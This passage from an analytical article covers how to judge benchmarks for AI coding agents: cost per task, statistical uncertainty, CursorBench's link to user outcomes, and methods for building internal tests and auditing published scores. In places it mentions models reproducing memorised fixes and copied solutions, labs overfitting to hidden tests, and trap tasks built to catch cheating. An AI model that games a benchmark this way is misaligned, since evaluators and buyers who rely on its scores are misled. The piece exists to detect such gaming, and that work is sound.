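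The choice of tasks also affects the results. Changes that have good tests and stay within a few modules are probably easier than average. But leaving out changes written entirely by AI removes much of the work that engineers already trust agents to do.

The cost figures are more useful than the ranking. Opus 4.8 costs about 1.7 times as much per token as Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens, so it cost more per task ($2.09, compared with $1.94 for Opus). Sonnet also passed fewer tasks, 81% compared with 87%.

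GLM 5.2 cost $1.28 per task, about a third less than Opus at $1.94. But switching Opus at high effort from Claude Code to Pi, a simple harness, cut its cost by more than half and lowered its pass rate only from 87% to 85%. The $1.94 figure probably comes from Claude Code, since it goes with the 87% pass rate. If so, Opus in Pi would cost about 93 cents per task, less than GLM. A company that wanted to save money might do better to keep Opus and change the harness.

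Databricks has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It says that only a mix of models gives the best performance for the price, and in the same post it promotes two of its own tools, one that logs model use and one that makes it easy to swap models. It also sells a data agent, Genie Code, which came first in a separate Databricks comparison on 401 tasks.

### Ten tasks and 640 runs

Real-SWE, which Specific Labs published in September 2026, uses code licensed from several companies, including an events app with more than 200,000 users and a service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. In one task, every invoice omits tax. The agent has to work out which businesses set their own rate, which need a rate from an outside tax service and which customers are exempt, and then file each settled sale with that service. The request describes the rules in a paragraph, and the agent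 has to find the relevant code.

Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each of ten tasks:

| Model | Harness | Passed, of 80 runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
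| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

Eight runs per task keep the run-to-run variance low. If all ten tasks were equally hard for Fable, its score would have a standard error of √(0.388 × 0.612 / 80), or 5.4 points, all from run-to-run variation. If Fable instead always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the 80 runs would contain only ten independent results, and the standard error would be √(0.388 × 0.612 / 10), or 15.4 points.

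The true standard error is somewhere between these extremes. If half the variance comes from reruns, it is about 11.5 points, and Fable's success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from 16% to 61%. Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra is four runs out of 80. The gap between first and last place is only about two standard errors, and because it is the largest of 28 possible gaps, chance may well have widened it. The benchmark shows that these ten jobs are hard for current agents, but it can't rank the agents.

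Specific Labs has licensed private code, so it has a stake in the idea that public code is no substitute. The low scores on its tasks don't prove this, because older models passed over 80% of Databricks' tasks, which are also private. The choice of task therefore matters much more than whether the code is public.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) is a fairer test of that idea because it uses the same design for public code and private company code. It reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones. GPT-5 fell further, from 23.1% to 14.9%, which put it behind Opus. The scores could have dropped because the public tasks were contaminated or because the private ones were harder. The difference between the two models is small enough in both sets to be chance.

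### Does CursorBench match what users experience?

A benchmark built from private work can still reward the wrong things, so Cursor compares CursorBench scores with the behavior of people using its editor.

Cursor takes its tasks from its own engineers' sessions. A tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that produced it, which gives Cursor a real request and a solution that somebody accepted. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the requests are deliberately short, agents grade the answers, and Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes two of the tasks. One is an error report followed by the single word "fix". The other blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model challenges the user or accepts the wrong diagnosis.

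Cursor also runs controlled experiments on live users. In one, it removed a search tool to see where agents did worse without it. Jain writes that CursorBench rankings follow these user measurements more closely than public benchmarks do, and supports the claim with a chart.

Outsiders can't check this, because Cursor doesn't publish the measurements or define them precisely. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) reads approximate values off the chart, taking lower numbers to mean a better result with users. On that reading, among the four models with both values, the two measures rank four of the six pairs differently, and the small model Haiku 4.5 does best with users. This contradicts Cursor's claim so strongly that the reading is probably wrong. Cursor could settle the matter by publishing a table of a dozen numbers.

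The CursorBench 4.1 scores from 1 December 2026 differ from the public leaderboards in some places. Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 8 points in Anthropic's FrontierCode figures but trails it by 1.6 points on CursorBench at the same two effort settings. Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on CursorBench with 65.4% at $10.67 per task, while Fable 5.2 at max effort scores 61.3% at $48.11 per task. The list includes no GPT-6 model.

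Cursor warns that small differences may mean nothing but doesn't report the number of tasks or a margin of error. The lead changed between the last two versions, which gives some idea of how unstable the results are. On version 4.0, Sonnet 5.5 at max effort was 2.6 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at high. Version 4.1 changed some instruction-following tasks and extended the time limit, and Argon is now 2.1 points ahead.

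Cursor sells its own model, Composer, and runs every model in its own harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in May 2026, Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks but beat Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on CursorBench at default settings. That may be because Cursor trained it for the same product. There is no sign that Cursor protects Composer's position, though, since Cursor's own table ranked it 73rd of 81 entries on the harder version 4.0 in November. Epoch AI also lists CursorBench results, but it copies them from Cursor, so they aren't independent confirmation.

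### Turning finished work into tasks

A team that wants its own ranking should first list everything it merged in the last few months, then sample tasks from the list at random, keeping each service and type of work in its usual proportion. People who pick tasks from memory tend to choose unusual ones.

In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, ezyang recommends adding a task whenever a top model fails it. The resulting set is good for testing whether a new prompt helps, but it is unfair for comparing the current model with a challenger because it collects only the current model's weak spots.

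The request given to the model should be the one an engineer typed, if it is still in the logs. In *RealSWE* (unrelated to Real-SWE), Lee (2026) compared real prompts with those in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. In 88% of the real prompts, users stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark prompts. Rewriting benchmark tasks to resemble real prompts lowered seven models' scores by an average of 6.4 points and changed some rankings. The missing information that mattered most was the desired behavior and the reason for the change. Steps to reproduce the problem made no measurable difference.

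If no request survives, someone has to write one from the finished change, and it's easy to leave out something the tests require. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for tests that depend on a name or file path that the request doesn't state and an agent couldn't infer. On one benchmark, parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Across several benchmarks, a third or more of the tasks described by release notes or language model summaries had these hidden requirements. They were almost absent where someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

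Short requests make this problem worse, since they leave more ways to be right. The remedy is to change the tests so that they check behavior through parts of the program that already exist. Before using a task, the team should run its tests on at least four versions of the code:

- the old code, which must fail
- the original developer's change, which must pass
- a correct solution written differently, which must pass
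- a lazy solution that handles only the obvious case, which must fail

Pigott did the first two checks on all 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE and supplied alternative and deliberately bad solutions for nearly half. An agent can help find suspicious tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents one that looks for problems such as hidden dependencies on the test machine. An engineer should still decide whether a task is faulty, without knowing which models passed it, because repairing tests only when a favorite model fails would bias the benchmark toward that model.

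The team then gives every model the same tasks, on the same machine and with the same time limit. It should use the harness and effort setting its engineers will use every day, even if that means testing each model in its own maker's product. It should also run the models during the same days and record every version number.

Someone on the team has to read the logs of both passing and failing runs. When Fable 5 did unusually well, Cursor's staff grew suspicious, read its runs and found real solutions. Databricks had the same suspicion and found copied solutions. Low scores need checking too, because a missing password or a broken installation can produce the same low score as a weak model. Reading twenty passes and twenty failures per model, chosen at random, should be enough to find a common fault.

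### A test with 60 tasks

Suppose a company uses model A and is considering model B, which costs $1 more per request. Its engineers make 1,000 requests a month, and each failure takes up half an hour of work, worth $50. Raising the success rate by one percentage point prevents ten failures a month and saves $500. Switching to B adds $1,000 a month, so B's success rate has to be 2 percentage points higher than A's to cover the extra cost.

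A team might run each model three times on each of 60 tasks. If two models both pass about 80% and half of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same task, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.2 points. The team would need about 2,100 tasks to reliably detect a true lead of 2 points.

Before the first run, the team writes down that it will switch to B only if B passes at least 15 more runs than A, a lead of 8.3 points. If B leads by exactly that much, there is about a 7% chance that its real advantage is below 2 points, assuming the team had no opinion beforehand. If B is really 12 points better, the team will switch about four times in five. If B is really 5 points better, the team will probably keep A, a mistake that costs it $1,500 a month.

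The next table shows what other designs would achieve. It assumes $2 per run, close to what Opus 4.8 cost Databricks, and three hours of preparation per task at $100 an hour.

| Tasks | Runs per task and model | Standard error of the difference | Cost of runs | Cost of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 7.3 points | $240 | $6,000 |
| 60 | 1 | 5.2 points | $240 | $18,000 |
| 60 | 3 | 4.2 points | $720 | $18,000 |
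| 60 | 10 | 3.8 points | $2,400 | $18,000 |
| 120 | 3 | 3.0 points | $1,440 | $36,000 |

Engineers' time is by far the largest expense, and three hours is an optimistic estimate for a difficult task. Going from one run to three is cheap and worthwhile, but going to ten adds little. The cost of runs can still matter at the most expensive settings. Fable 5.2 at max effort cost $48.11 per task on CursorBench, and at that price 180 runs would cost about $8,700.

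Once it has the results, the team should replace the assumed standard error with a measured one, calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the 60 task-by-task differences by √60.

Review time could reverse the result. If B's patches each take one minute longer to review, the team spends almost 17 more hours a month on review. That costs $1,667, which offsets more than 3 percentage points of success rate. The team can measure the difference by removing the models' names from about 40 passing patches and timing reviewers as they read them. The reviewers can also note which patches they would merge, since a patch that passes the tests may still not be fit to merge.

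### When a team shouldn't bother

At 1,000 requests a month, a lead of 8.3 points is worth about $3,200 after subtracting the better model's higher price. The test would take six months to pay for itself, and by then both models would probably have successors. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after less than three months. At 10,000 requests a month, the same test would pay for itself in under three weeks. Later comparisons would cost less because they can reuse the tasks.

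Comparing models is also a waste if the company's contracts or security rules allow only one supplier, or if the current model already succeeds at nearly everything people ask of it. A codebase with few software tests needs more of them before a team compares models on it.

Smaller teams can still keep ten or twenty tasks to catch specific failures. For example, Fable 5 failed all three attempts at one of the Rails tasks because the request was phrased like a report from a security test, while Fable 5.1 handled the same request without trouble. A set that small is much less reliable for overall scores. Ruby on Rails reports that Fable 5.1 completed about 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs but "got unlucky in the official run".

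### What to demand of published scores

Teams that don't run their own test depend on other people's, and so do most buyers. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Ganhotra proposes one norm for anyone who publishes such scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The publisher should report

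- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the publisher did to keep answers from leaking
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise scores on internal benchmarks, such as CursorBench and OpenAI's Expert-SWE. By this standard, Databricks described its review and its leak well but omitted the number of tasks, the most basic fact about uncertainty. The list should also include the harness and the effort setting.

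One objection is that audits speed up contamination. To show that a test is unfair, an auditor has to explain its unstated requirements, and that explanation may end up in the next model's training data. Ding's audit, for example, comes with additions to the task descriptions that supply the missing details a model would need to pass.

This objection is weak for benchmarks made from public pull requests, because the fixes are already on GitHub and models have been reproducing them from memory. OpenAI could publish its verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro as a list of task numbers, each marked sound or broken, and reveal almost nothing about the fixes.

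The objection is stronger for private tasks, but *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that private evaluations depend on the continued goodwill of their owners. Secrecy also doesn't fully prevent overfitting, because a lab that submits many versions of a model to a hidden test can use the scores as a guide.

Publishers can disclose a lot without revealing any tasks. Artificial Analysis keeps the FrontierCode tasks private but names the model that judges them (GPT-6 Luna at medium effort), the number of runs and the rule for copied solutions. If a benchmark is half public, like Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, outsiders can audit the public tasks in full and check whether any model does suspiciously better on them than on the private ones. A publisher can also release its tasks and the complete audit after retiring them. Readers wouldn't have to wait long, because coding benchmarks now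 last only months.

A team can also design its benchmark to reveal contamination. In Ishida Lab's *CapBencher*, the benchmark's maker gives a question several correct answers and randomly picks one to count. With two equally good answers, a model that knows the subject perfectly should still score only about 50%, so a score well above that means it has seen the answers or been tuned to them. Faulty tasks on SWE-bench Verified accidentally revealed contamination in a similar way when GPT-5.2 supplied a parameter name it could hardly have guessed.

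If every task had two such answers, all the gaps between honest models would shrink by half, and a benchmark of 100 tasks would be too small to measure them reliably. But a benchmark maker could add 20 trap tasks and leave them out of the main score. An honest model would pass about ten of them at most, so a model that passed 18 would give the maker reason to suspect cheating.
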